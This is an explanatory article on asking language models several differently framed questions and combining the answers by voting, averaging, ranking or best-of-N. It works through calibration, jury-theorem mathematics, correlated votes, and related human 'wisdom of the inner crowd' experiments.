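# Asking a language model several differently framed questions about the same input: effects on accuracy and confidence, and the use of ranking

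## Background: ways of asking a model more than once

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, computes what text is likely to follow a given piece of text. Its answer to a question may change when the question is repeated or slightly reworded. Researchers use this variation by asking about the same input several times, often framing the question differently, and combining the answers by a vote, a ranking or some other rule.

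These methods often raise scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, but it is less clear why. The extra questions might improve the model's reasoning, or they might only average out noise. If they only average out noise, repeating one question would work just as well, and a gain on a weak model might shrink on a strong one.

*Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) includes the example "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks." The task is to name the logical fallacy, or type of faulty reasoning, in the sentence. The paper's label is faulty generalization, but this is less obvious than it looks. If Annie is a girl, the conclusion does follow from the premise, and the problem is the premise itself. One could also argue for "ad populum", the appeal to what everybody likes.

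### How a model arrives at an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

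A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If *z* is the score of a token *v* and *T* is the temperature, then

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_w / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens *w*. Suppose that only three labels are possible for the Annie sentence, that each is a single token, and that faulty generalization scores 2, ad populum 1 and false causality 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so about one run in three returns something other than faulty generalization, from an identical prompt. At 0.5 the top label rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists 0.7 as a common setting for factual tasks, 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing and zero for code and mathematics.

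Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee a repeatable answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server's workload varied. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When the engineers kept the order of additions constant, all 1,000 responses were identical.

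A one-word label leaves less room for such drift than a long text, so people who want varied answers usually raise the temperature. How much this helps depends on the prompt. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) combined answers from prompts that contained worked examples. With examples representative of the data, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 increased F1, an accuracy-like score between 0 and 1, from 0.557 to 0.636. With random examples, the same change in temperature barely changed F1 (0.596 before, 0.591 after).

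### Ways of asking again

Plain resampling means asking the identical prompt several times with sampling switched on. Every other way of asking again changes the framing, which is the angle from which a question about the input is written. A framed question is a question written from one such angle.

| Way of asking | What changes | Example for the Annie sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | Only the random draw | "Which fallacy does this text contain?", five times over |
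| Paraphrase | The wording | "What kind of faulty reasoning appears in this text?" |
| Role or viewpoint | The person the model is to answer as | "You are a logic teacher marking an essay. Which fallacy does this text contain?" |
| Solution strategy | The procedure | "List the premises and the conclusion, find the weakest premise, then name the fallacy." |
| Counterargument | Attention goes to what an opponent would reply | "How does the counterargument challenge the assumption that all girls like Starbucks?" |
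| Explanation | Attention goes to how the argument works | "How does this text perpetuate harmful gender stereotypes and restrict individual expression?" |
| Goal | Attention goes to what the speaker wants | "What does this text reveal about the speaker's attitude towards girls and their preferences?" |

The counterargument, explanation and goal questions in the table are examples from Jeong and colleagues, who call them queries and use a model to generate them. None of the three is a request to name the fallacy. The model is given the question with the sentence and produces a label without writing an answer to the question. The question therefore works like a hint, and it can be a poor one. For example, the explanation question about Annie points the model towards stereotyping, which is a moral problem with the sentence and only indirectly a logical one.

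*Say It Another Way* (2025) documents that paraphrasing a question can change a model's answer, even though a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, but that average accuracy changes little. Gemma3-12B, the best model in that comparison, got 56.7% on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, in their original wording, and 55.5% and 54.3% under two methods of paraphrasing. Some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and voting across paraphrases is meant to exploit this instability.

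*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also covers roles and strategies. It reports that role prompts improve benchmark accuracy only "in some cases". One strategy it describes is program-of-thoughts, in which the model writes code and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. This works well for mathematics but less well for questions of meaning, so it would not help much in Annie's case. A set of strategies that suits one task can be useless for another, so someone has to choose the set to fit the task.

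### What to do with the answers

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. It needs a test for whether two answers are the same, and *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) includes one in its definition. Matching answers is difficult for fallacies because the same mistake can have different names, such as "hasty generalization" and "faulty generalization", which Jeong and colleagues merged across their datasets.

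Voting across different prompts was already an established technique by 2021, but most later work uses a version called self-consistency as its baseline. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason step by step, drew 40 samples for each question and kept the most frequent final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4%. This compares 40 answers with one, so the two methods did not use the same number of model calls or tokens.

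A vote throws away how probable each answer was. Averaging keeps this information. For *K* prompts about an input *x*, *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), an early survey, gives the averaged probability of an answer *z* as

P(z | x) = (1/K) Σ P(z | prompt_i(x)).

Voting and averaging can disagree. Suppose two framed questions each give ad populum 55% and faulty generalization 45%, while a third gives faulty generalization 95% and ad populum 5%. Ad populum wins the vote two to one, but faulty generalization has the higher average, at 62%. Whether the average is the better guide depends on how well the model's probabilities track its accuracy, and often they track it poorly. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole response, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the unweighted vote. The model had assigned nearly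 the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong.

Confidence ranking orders the framed questions, or the answers, by the model's confidence under each. For the Annie sentence, Jeong and colleagues show confidences of 0.82 with the explanation question, 0.64 with the goal question and 0.50 with the counterargument question. To get an answer from the ranking, one can take the label from the top of the list. Jeong and colleagues instead put all three questions and their order into a final prompt, a procedure they call prompt ranking.

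Other methods, such as best-of-N, generate N answers and use a checker or scorer to pick one. Many papers only count whether any of the N answers is right, which measures what a perfect checker would achieve. For computer code, the checker can run tests. No such test exists for a fallacy label, so the checker has to be another model, or the same model again, and it can make errors of its own. *$V_1$* (2026) cites evidence that models scoring their own solutions one at a time lean towards accepting wrong ones, and proposes comparing solutions in pairs instead. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes combining a checker with voting, so that each answer's vote is weighted by the checker's score.

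Finally, a prompt can include the model's earlier output. *The Prompt Report* describes one technique that puts all the answers into a prompt and has the model select the majority answer, which helps when the answers are free text and a program cannot count them. Another puts in the chains of reasoning, finished or not, and has the model generate a new answer from them, which may not appear in any of the earlier attempts.

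### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can be high even when a model misses every example of a rare class. Suppose 90 of 100 texts are faulty generalizations and 10 are ad hominem, an attack on the person. A model that outputs "faulty generalization" every time has an accuracy of 90%. F1 is a stricter measure, calculated for each class as 2pr/(p + r), where precision *p* is the share of texts given the label that belong to the class, and recall *r* is the share of texts in the class that are given the label. Here F1 is 0.95 for faulty generalization and 0 for ad hominem. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes, 0.47, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

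Confidence has several definitions. One uses token log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. If the model gave "faulty" a probability of 0.80 and then "generalization" 0.95, the logarithms are −0.22 and −0.05. They sum to −0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76 for the whole label. Each added token can only lower the sum, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. Jeong and colleagues use the sum itself and instruct the model to return only the label, because extra words would reduce the score.

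Stated confidence is a number, such as "90%", that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. Because the model generates this number as text, it may not match the underlying probabilities. Other ways to estimate confidence are to put the question and answer into a new prompt and ask whether the answer is correct, or to sample several answers and calculate the share that agree.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, it is overconfident, with a gap of 30 percentage points. If it attaches 50% confidence to each of another 100 answers and 50 are right, the gap is zero. Expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which gives 15 percentage points for all 200 answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against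 confidence.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar case. Raw answer probabilities from two models, Qwen and Jais, were overconfident in both languages. Dividing the scores by a fitted temperature, using the same formula as in sampling, removed most of the calibration error. But Jais's confidence was then close to its average accuracy on almost every question. Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, was at most 0.60, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. This matters for any method that ranks by confidence, because ranking depends on differences in confidence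 between answers and hardly at all on the average level.

### Where a gain could come from

If a method that asks several framed questions labels more fallacies correctly than a single prompt does, at least four mechanisms could explain the improvement, alone or together.

The questions may add new content to the prompt. If the prompt includes the remark that the speaker assumes something about all girls without evidence, the model is more likely to continue with "faulty generalization". The counterargument, explanation and goal framings rely on this mechanism. If it is the main one, the content of the questions should matter a great deal.

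Extra computation may also explain a gain from asking several questions. Each token a model generates takes another run of the network, and a longer chain of reasoning gives later tokens more to build on. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) uses the term test-time scaling for any method that uses more computation to answer without changing the model. The model may generate many separate answers in parallel, or work in sequence, with each step building on the one before. A gain from extra computation should also appear if the model simply reasons for longer about the original question.

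Repeated answers also average out random error. If the model favours the right label but sometimes samples a wrong one, a vote removes much of the error, provided the wrong answers do not all agree. This requires no new insight into Annie, so plain resampling should work just as well.

The remaining possibility is that the right label is already among the answers and the method is only better at picking it out. A vote uses only the agreement between answers, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) calls "a lossy statistic" because it ignores the reasoning behind each answer. The paper reports better calibration and selection with a checker trained on the whole set of attempts.

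Separating these mechanisms requires suitable control experiments. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) checks a proof with 12 different prompts and combines the verdicts. It compares this method with the best single prompt repeated 12 times, and with one long prompt that merges all 12 and runs once. The 12 different prompts did better than both, even though the repeats used the most favourable voting threshold, chosen after the fact. The merged prompt contained the same instructions but did about as well as an ordinary single prompt, so new content was not enough by itself. The repeats used as many calls and votes as the different prompts, so neither the number of calls nor the averaging of sampling noise explains the whole difference. The paper attributes the improvement to different prompts producing less correlated votes. On this explanation, combining the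 votes also averages over mistakes that come from individual prompts, which repeating one prompt leaves in place.

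## What the theory of voting predicts

The mathematics of combining votes is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how likely a jury is to be right when the majority decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. There are two possible verdicts, every juror is right with the same probability *p*, *p* is greater than 1/2, and the jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions a larger jury (with an odd number of members) is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. For *N* jurors it is

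P = Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j), summed over all j > N/2,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* jurors out of *N*. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of 3 is right 65% of the time, the majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. Below one half, the theorem works in reverse. Jurors who are right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 35% of the time with 3 members and 2% of the time with 101.

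Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they heard the same lying witness or sat in the same hot courtroom. The encyclopedia calls these shared influences common causes. Repeated answers from a language model have many common causes, since they come from the same network, training data and prompt.

### How much correlated votes are worth

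Survey statisticians have a correction for this problem, because people in one household tend to give similar answers. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, a study of a mathematics competition called AIMO 3, applies it to a model's votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between two votes being right. It is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. N_eff is the effective number of votes.

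The formula for N_eff comes from comparing variances. If a right vote counts as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, each vote has variance p(1 − p), and the average of *N* independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/N. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average has the larger variance p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. N_eff is the number of independent votes whose average would have this same variance.

Nitarach's example has eight votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.3. The formula gives 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3) = 8/3.1, or about 2.6 effective votes. Adding more votes of the same kind hardly helps. With 32 votes, the effective number is 3.1, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 helps more, since eight votes then give 4.7 effective votes.

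This is the main theoretical argument for asking differently framed questions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, found that varying the prompt template lowered the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average. A reduction of that size would lower the correlation in Nitarach's example from 0.30 to 0.25 and raise the number of effective votes only slightly, from 2.6 to 2.9.

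*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts N_eff into an approximate accuracy for the majority,

P ≈ Φ( (p − 1/2) / √(p(1 − p)/N_eff) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 0.6, eight independent votes give about 72%, and eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 give about 63%.

These figures are rough, because N_eff only matches the variance. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a group whose members all copy a single vote with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently, so every pair has correlation ρ. With ρ = 0.3 and *p* = 0.6 again, a very large group copies one vote in 30% of cases and is then right 60% of the time. In the other 70% it is almost certainly right, so its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1, or 88%. The normal approximation gives 65% for the same correlation. So we can't predict from N_eff alone how much voting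 will improve accuracy.

### Repeating one prompt on one question

The correlation in these formulas describes a whole set of questions. For one fixed question and prompt, plain resampling produces independent answers, since each is a separate random draw from the same probabilities. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this using a small Llama model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem in each of five sessions. The correlation was 0.40 across all problems but only 0.0007 within a problem, so almost all of it arose because some problems were harder than others.

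Differences in difficulty between questions limit how much voting can improve accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time on two thirds of them and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 60%, and the correlation between its votes across questions is 0.33. With enough votes, the majority is almost always right on the easier questions and almost always wrong on the harder ones, so accuracy levels off at 67%, whereas Condorcet's theorem with *p* = 0.6 would predict near-perfect accuracy.

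The encyclopedia describes a tension between the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence. When each question is considered separately, the votes are independent, but voters are no better than chance on misleading questions. Voters are competent on average when all questions are considered together, but their votes are then correlated.

It also follows that the correlation can't be estimated from one question's samples alone. When the accuracy in the formula comes from the same *N* votes, the result is −1/(N − 1) whatever the answers are. Nitarach used this method, reported 19 negative values, and concluded that different prompts had no correlation left to remove. But the reported value of −0.143 is what the formula gives for any eight votes, so these estimates can't show whether different prompts could help.

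With more than two possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is the most common, even if it gets less than half of the votes. If there are four options and the right one has a probability of 50%, with the rest split evenly, it is three times as likely as each other option. In Bay and Yearick's data, the right answer made up more than half of the samples on 20% of problems but was the most common answer on 45%.

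The general rule for plain resampling follows from the law of large numbers. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches its probability, so the vote converges on

y_vote = argmax p(y | x),

the model's most probable answer. If that answer is right, the vote's accuracy on this question goes to 1. If it is wrong, the accuracy goes to 0, even if the right answer is only slightly less probable. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) covers ties too: when a right and a wrong answer are equally probable, each comes out ahead half the time.

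Voting can converge slowly. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that a vote needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the gap in probability between the top two answers. For a gap of 5 percentage points, that is about 400 samples. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that when a wrong answer has a higher probability (p_w) than the right one (p_r), a vote over N samples is right with probability at most exp(−N(√p_w − √p_r)²). If p_r is 40% and p_w is 45%, this bound is still 55% after 400 samples and falls to about 1% after 3,000. Most experiments use far fewer samples, so the long-run result shows whether voting raises or lowers accuracy, but the actual change may be much smaller.

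In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many small losses. A question on which the model was right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one on which it was right 50% of the time can gain up to 50.

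### Mixing several framings

A vote over framings follows the same rule with a different set of probabilities. If *k* framings f_1 to f_k each supply an equal share of the votes, the relevant distribution is their mixture,

p_mix(y | x) = (1/k) Σ p(y | x, f_i),

and the vote converges on the mixture's most probable answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a version of this for randomly drawn variants of a model. If the top answer leads by a margin γ and there are *A* possible answers, a vote of *K* variants returns the top answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)exp(−Kγ²/2). The same argument applies to framings drawn at random.

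This lets us work out when mixing helps. The table below compares repeating one framing with mixing three. The last column gives the accuracy with only three votes, assuming that the remaining probability is spread over rare answers that no two votes share and that we break ties at random.

| Case | Repeating one framing | Mixing three framings | Accuracy with three votes, repeated and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
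| (a) Each framing favours a different wrong answer | Right 40%, top wrong answer 45%: fails | Right 40%, top wrong answer 15%: succeeds | 41.5% and 49.6% |
| (b) All framings favour the same wrong answer | Right 40%, top wrong answer 45%: fails | Right 40%, top wrong answer 45%: fails | 41.5% and 41.5% |
| (c) One good framing and two weaker ones | Right 50%, top wrong answer 30%: succeeds | Right 37%, top wrong answer 40%: fails | 58.0% and 39.1% |

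In case (a), no framing is better than the others, and voting over repeated answers to any one of them fails. But each wrong answer gets 45% under only one of the three framings, so its share of the mixture is 15%, while the right answer keeps its 40%. For the Annie sentence, the counterargument question would lead the model towards ad populum, the explanation question towards another wrong label and the goal question towards a third, with the right answer, faulty generalization, a close second each time. The 25-point lead also makes the vote converge quickly. By the 1/Δ² rule, it takes on the order of 16 votes.

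In case (b), every framing has the same accuracy, but the mistakes are the same too. If the model wrongly answers ad populum to all three questions, the mixture is identical to each of its parts, and varying the wording doesn't help. This could easily happen when the error comes from something the model learned in training or from an ambiguity in the sentence.

Case (c) shows that mixing framings can lower accuracy. The good framing gives the right answer 50% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The two weaker framings each give the right answer 30% of the time and that same wrong answer 45% of the time. Averaged across the three framings, the right answer has a probability of (50 + 30 + 30)/3, or 37%, and the wrong one (30 + 45 + 45)/3, or 40%. Three mixed votes are right 39.1% of the time, which is worse than asking the good framing once. The encyclopedia describes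 the same trade-off for committees, where a less competent member adds a vote but lowers the average competence. Nitarach attributes the failure of mixed strategies on olympiad problems to this trade-off.

Different framings help a vote if they agree less often on wrong answers without lowering accuracy too much. Low correlation alone isn't enough, since a framing that produced random answers would correlate very little with the others and still be useless.

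### Why best-of-N is easier to improve

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, compare voting with best-of-N under a perfect checker. Their Proposition 5.1 concerns a single question with right answer y*. As *N* grows,

- majority-vote accuracy converges to 1 if and only if p(y*) = max p(y), so the right answer has to be the most probable one;
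- best-of-N accuracy converges to 1 if and only if p(y*) > 0, so the right answer only has to be possible.

The paper's appendix makes a small correction to the condition for voting. The right answer must be the only one with the highest probability, because a tie leaves the vote to chance. Best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p(y*))^N, which is the chance that the right answer, y*, appears at least once in N attempts. If the right answer has a probability of 5%, that chance is 34% for 8 attempts and 99% for 100, but a vote would almost never choose it if another answer were far more common.

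In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each gave 16 responses to each of the same 150 questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was right 87.7% of the time. Even a perfect checker would have corrected only 43% of the wrong votes, because the other cases had no right answer among the responses.

Best-of-N results can also look too good when there are few possible answers. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. For a task such as naming a fallacy from a short list, a method could raise the best-of-N score just by making the model's answers more random.

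Theorem 3.5 in the same paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues explains why variety helps best-of-N. Let *q* be the logarithm of the probability that one attempt fails, for a given question, framing and sampling setting. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Variation: on any question that isn't hopeless under every framing, *q* changes from one framing to another. On average it differs from its mean over framings by at least some μ > 0.
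- Fidelity: every framing is nearly as good as the original. If all *N* attempts use one alternative framing, the chance that they all fail, averaged over questions, is at most 1 + ε times the chance under the original framing, with ε below 1.

Write P_div(N) for the probability that *N* attempts with varied framings all fail, and P_reg(N) for the same probability with the original framing. The theorem states that

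P_div(N) ≤ [P_reg(N) − P_reg(∞)] / (1 + C_N) + P_div(∞), with P_div(∞) ≤ P_reg(∞),

where C_N increases with *N* and grows at least in proportion to μ²N/(1 + ε). The terms with ∞ are the shares of questions that remain unsolved however many attempts the model makes. In words, varied framings leave no more questions permanently unsolved than the original framing does, and they approach their limit faster.

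For example, suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of two kinds of question. Framing 1 gets the first kind right 10% of the time and the second kind 90% of the time, and framing 2 does the opposite, so both have an average accuracy of 50%. Two attempts with framing 1 both fail on 81% of the first kind and 1% of the second, or 41% overall. With one attempt per framing, both attempts fail on 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of each kind. Using both framings therefore raises best-of-2 accuracy from 59% to 91%.

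Since the guaranteed improvement grows with μ²/(1 + ε), Wang, Chen and colleagues derive a trade-off between diversity and fidelity. A near-verbatim rewording changes the model's chances very little, so μ is small. An irrelevant addition, such as a baking tip, may change them a lot but also makes the answers worse, so ε is large. The best framings should lie between these extremes, and in their experiments ideas about how to solve the problem did better than both rewordings and baking tips.

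The theorem shows that varied framings help if both assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that they fail otherwise. One very good framing among several bad ones could still solve questions that the original never solves. The proof also leaves the constants in C_N unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate the gain at, for example, eight attempts. The theorem doesn't apply to voting, where a framing that makes the right answer possible but still uncommon doesn't change the result. A paper that reports a best-of-N gain from different framings therefore hasn't shown that voting over the same answers would also produce a gain.

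### Three comparisons that separate the causes

When a vote over *k* framed questions beats a single plain answer, the gain may come from averaging, content or diversity, and three comparisons separate these sources. Cases (a) and (c) show the result each comparison would give with three votes, if the good framing in case (c) is used as the plain prompt.

| Comparison | Effect it shows | Case (a) | Case (c) |
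|---|---|---|---|
| *k* plain samples against one plain sample | Averaging | 40.0% to 41.5% | 50.0% to 58.0% |
| One framed answer against one plain answer | Content | 40.0% to 40.0% | 50.0% to 36.7% |
| *k* framings against *k* plain samples | Diversity | 41.5% to 49.6% | 58.0% to 39.1% |

In case (a), a paper whose only comparison was between the three framings and one plain answer would report a gain of 9.6 points. Averaging accounts for 1.5 of those points and diversity for the other 8.1. The content of the framings adds nothing, since a single framed answer is no better than a plain one.

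Comparing *k* framings with *k* plain samples isolates the effect of diversity only when the framings are about as good as the plain prompt. In case (c), the framings score 18.9 points lower, but nearly all of that loss comes from their weaker content. If the model answered each framing three times and voted within each, the average accuracy over the three framings would be 39.5%, almost the same as the 39.1% from mixing them. Conversely, *k* framings can beat *k* plain samples just because one of the framings is a better prompt. Comparing them with *k* runs of the best single framing guards against this, as in the proof-checking experiment that compared 12 prompts with 12 runs of the best one.

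A comparison that gives each method the same number of calls has to count the calls used for preparation. If a model first writes the framed questions, for example, the plain method should get extra samples to match.

Condorcet's theorem does not apply to Jeong and colleagues' prompt ranking, because the method takes a single answer from one final prompt and involves no vote. One can still run the comparison for content, which tests whether the different framings matter, by replacing them in the final prompt with the same number of copies or paraphrases of one question and keeping everything else the same.

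## Experiments with people who answer the same question twice

Psychologists made this kind of comparison with people before researchers tried it with language models. In the basic design, a person estimates a quantity twice, and the experimenters check whether the average of the two estimates is closer to the truth than the first. They measure the gain from averaging alone by simply asking people to guess again, and test whether a different framing adds to that gain by giving an instruction such as "assume that you were wrong" before the second guess.

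### Averaging two guesses

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess for each question, either immediately or three weeks later, depending on the group. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with Belgian psychology students and registered their methods in advance. The table gives the mean squared error of the guesses, in squared percentage points. Steegen and colleagues calculated the figures for the original experiment from Vul and Pashler's data.

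| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. The second guess was worse than the first, so people had not looked up the answers or thought of better ones in the meantime. The gain was small, and for the 471 students who guessed again immediately, the typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 24.3 to 23.3 percentage points.

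The effect of waiting is less certain. In the original experiment, averaging the two guesses improved on the first guess by 95 points of squared error when the second guess came three weeks later, but by only 47 when it came immediately. In the replication the gains were 50 and 48, which is no real difference. Measured against the mean error of the two single guesses, the table shows that the delay increased the gain from averaging in both experiments, from 15% to 22% in the original and from 10% to 16% in the replication. But the replication's delayed second guesses were much worse than the first ones, which seems to have offset most of that benefit. The same trade-off between diversity and fidelity arises when a model gets differently framed prompts.

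A much larger dataset also suggests that waiting between guesses helps. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018), van Dolder and van den Assem analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors estimated how many objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass. When players entered two guesses at once, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging them reduced squared error by 16–18% relative to the mean squared error of the single guesses. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reduction about 30%. But players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

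### Assuming that the first guess was wrong

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether framing the second question differently works better than repeating it. They asked 101 students in Basel to estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. A control group of 51 simply estimated again. The other 50 followed four steps: assume that the first estimate is wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons make it too high or too low, and estimate again. Herzog and Hertwig call this dialectical bootstrapping.

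The aim is to get a second estimate whose error differs from that of the first, ideally one on the other side of the truth, which psychologists call bracketing. Suppose an event happened in 1700 and someone's first guess is 1710. The average of the two guesses will be closer to 1700 than the first guess if the second falls between 1670 and 1710. A second guess that errs in the opposite direction can therefore help even if it is almost three times as wrong as the first.

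Averaging reduced the error by 0.3% in the control group and by 4.1% in the dialectical group. The true date fell between the two estimates 7.9% of the time in the control group and 13.6% of the time in the dialectical group. The groups also had different rules for winning a prize, so Herzog and Hertwig ran another control group under the dialectical group's rule. Averaging reduced that group's error by only 0.7%, so the prize rule does not explain the difference. The groups still differed in one other way, because only the dialectical group could see their first estimates.

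White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage for the dialectical group. They objected to Herzog and Hertwig's method of calculating each student's improvement on each of the 40 questions and taking the median. Students in the control group gave the same date twice on 20.2% of questions, compared with 0.7% in the dialectical group, and an identical second guess counts as an improvement of zero. If a student improves on 18 questions, gets worse on 14 and repeats the answer on 8, the median improvement is zero. The median was zero for 29 of the 51 control students.

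White and Antonakis instead compared the median error of each student's first estimates with the median error of the averages. Averaging reduced the error by 5.1 years in the dialectical group (from 130.9 to 125.8), the control group (from 130.5 to 125.4) and the additional control group.

In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accept that the advantage depends on the measure. They argue that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact that a measure shouldn't have to ignore. This is a fair defence of counting the repeated answers, but it mainly shows that the instructions made people change their guesses more often. The reanalysis gives little reason to think that the extra changes brought the averages closer to the truth.

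Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, removed the remaining difference between the groups by varying the instructions separately from whether people could see their first estimate. They asked 285 people to estimate animals' lifespans, brain weights and similar properties. When the analysis included everyone, the dialectical instructions did no better than a plain second guess. The instructions did better when the analysis left out the highest and lowest fifth of participants' results in each group, as Herzog and Hertwig's had, but the gain was only about 1.5%.

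Another framing in the same experiment had more consistent results. It told people to think of two similar animals they knew well, estimate the property for those, and use the results to make a new estimate. With everyone included, averaging reduced error by 2.6% for people who could see their first estimate and by 3.9% for those who could not. Error fell more than with a plain second guess, with or without trimming. It also fell more than with the dialectical instructions, but that difference was not statistically significant. In prompting terms, this framing is a solution strategy, because it gives people a new way to reach an answer without requiring them to reject a first answer that may have been good.

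### Framings that make the second guess worse

One of the dialectical steps, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, can by itself reduce the benefit of averaging their two guesses. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine studies with 8,465 people, some of whom answered this question before guessing again. In a laboratory study with 457 participants, the average was better than the first guess 55.2% of the time without the question and 49.1% of the time with it.

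The question made people move further from the middle of the scale 40% of the time instead of 29%. Most first guesses were already too extreme, so this was usually the wrong direction. The question also raised the correlation between the two guesses from 0.55 to 0.72. When the true answer was extreme, the question helped instead. The same wording can therefore improve or worsen the average, depending on which mistakes people tend to make on a set of questions.

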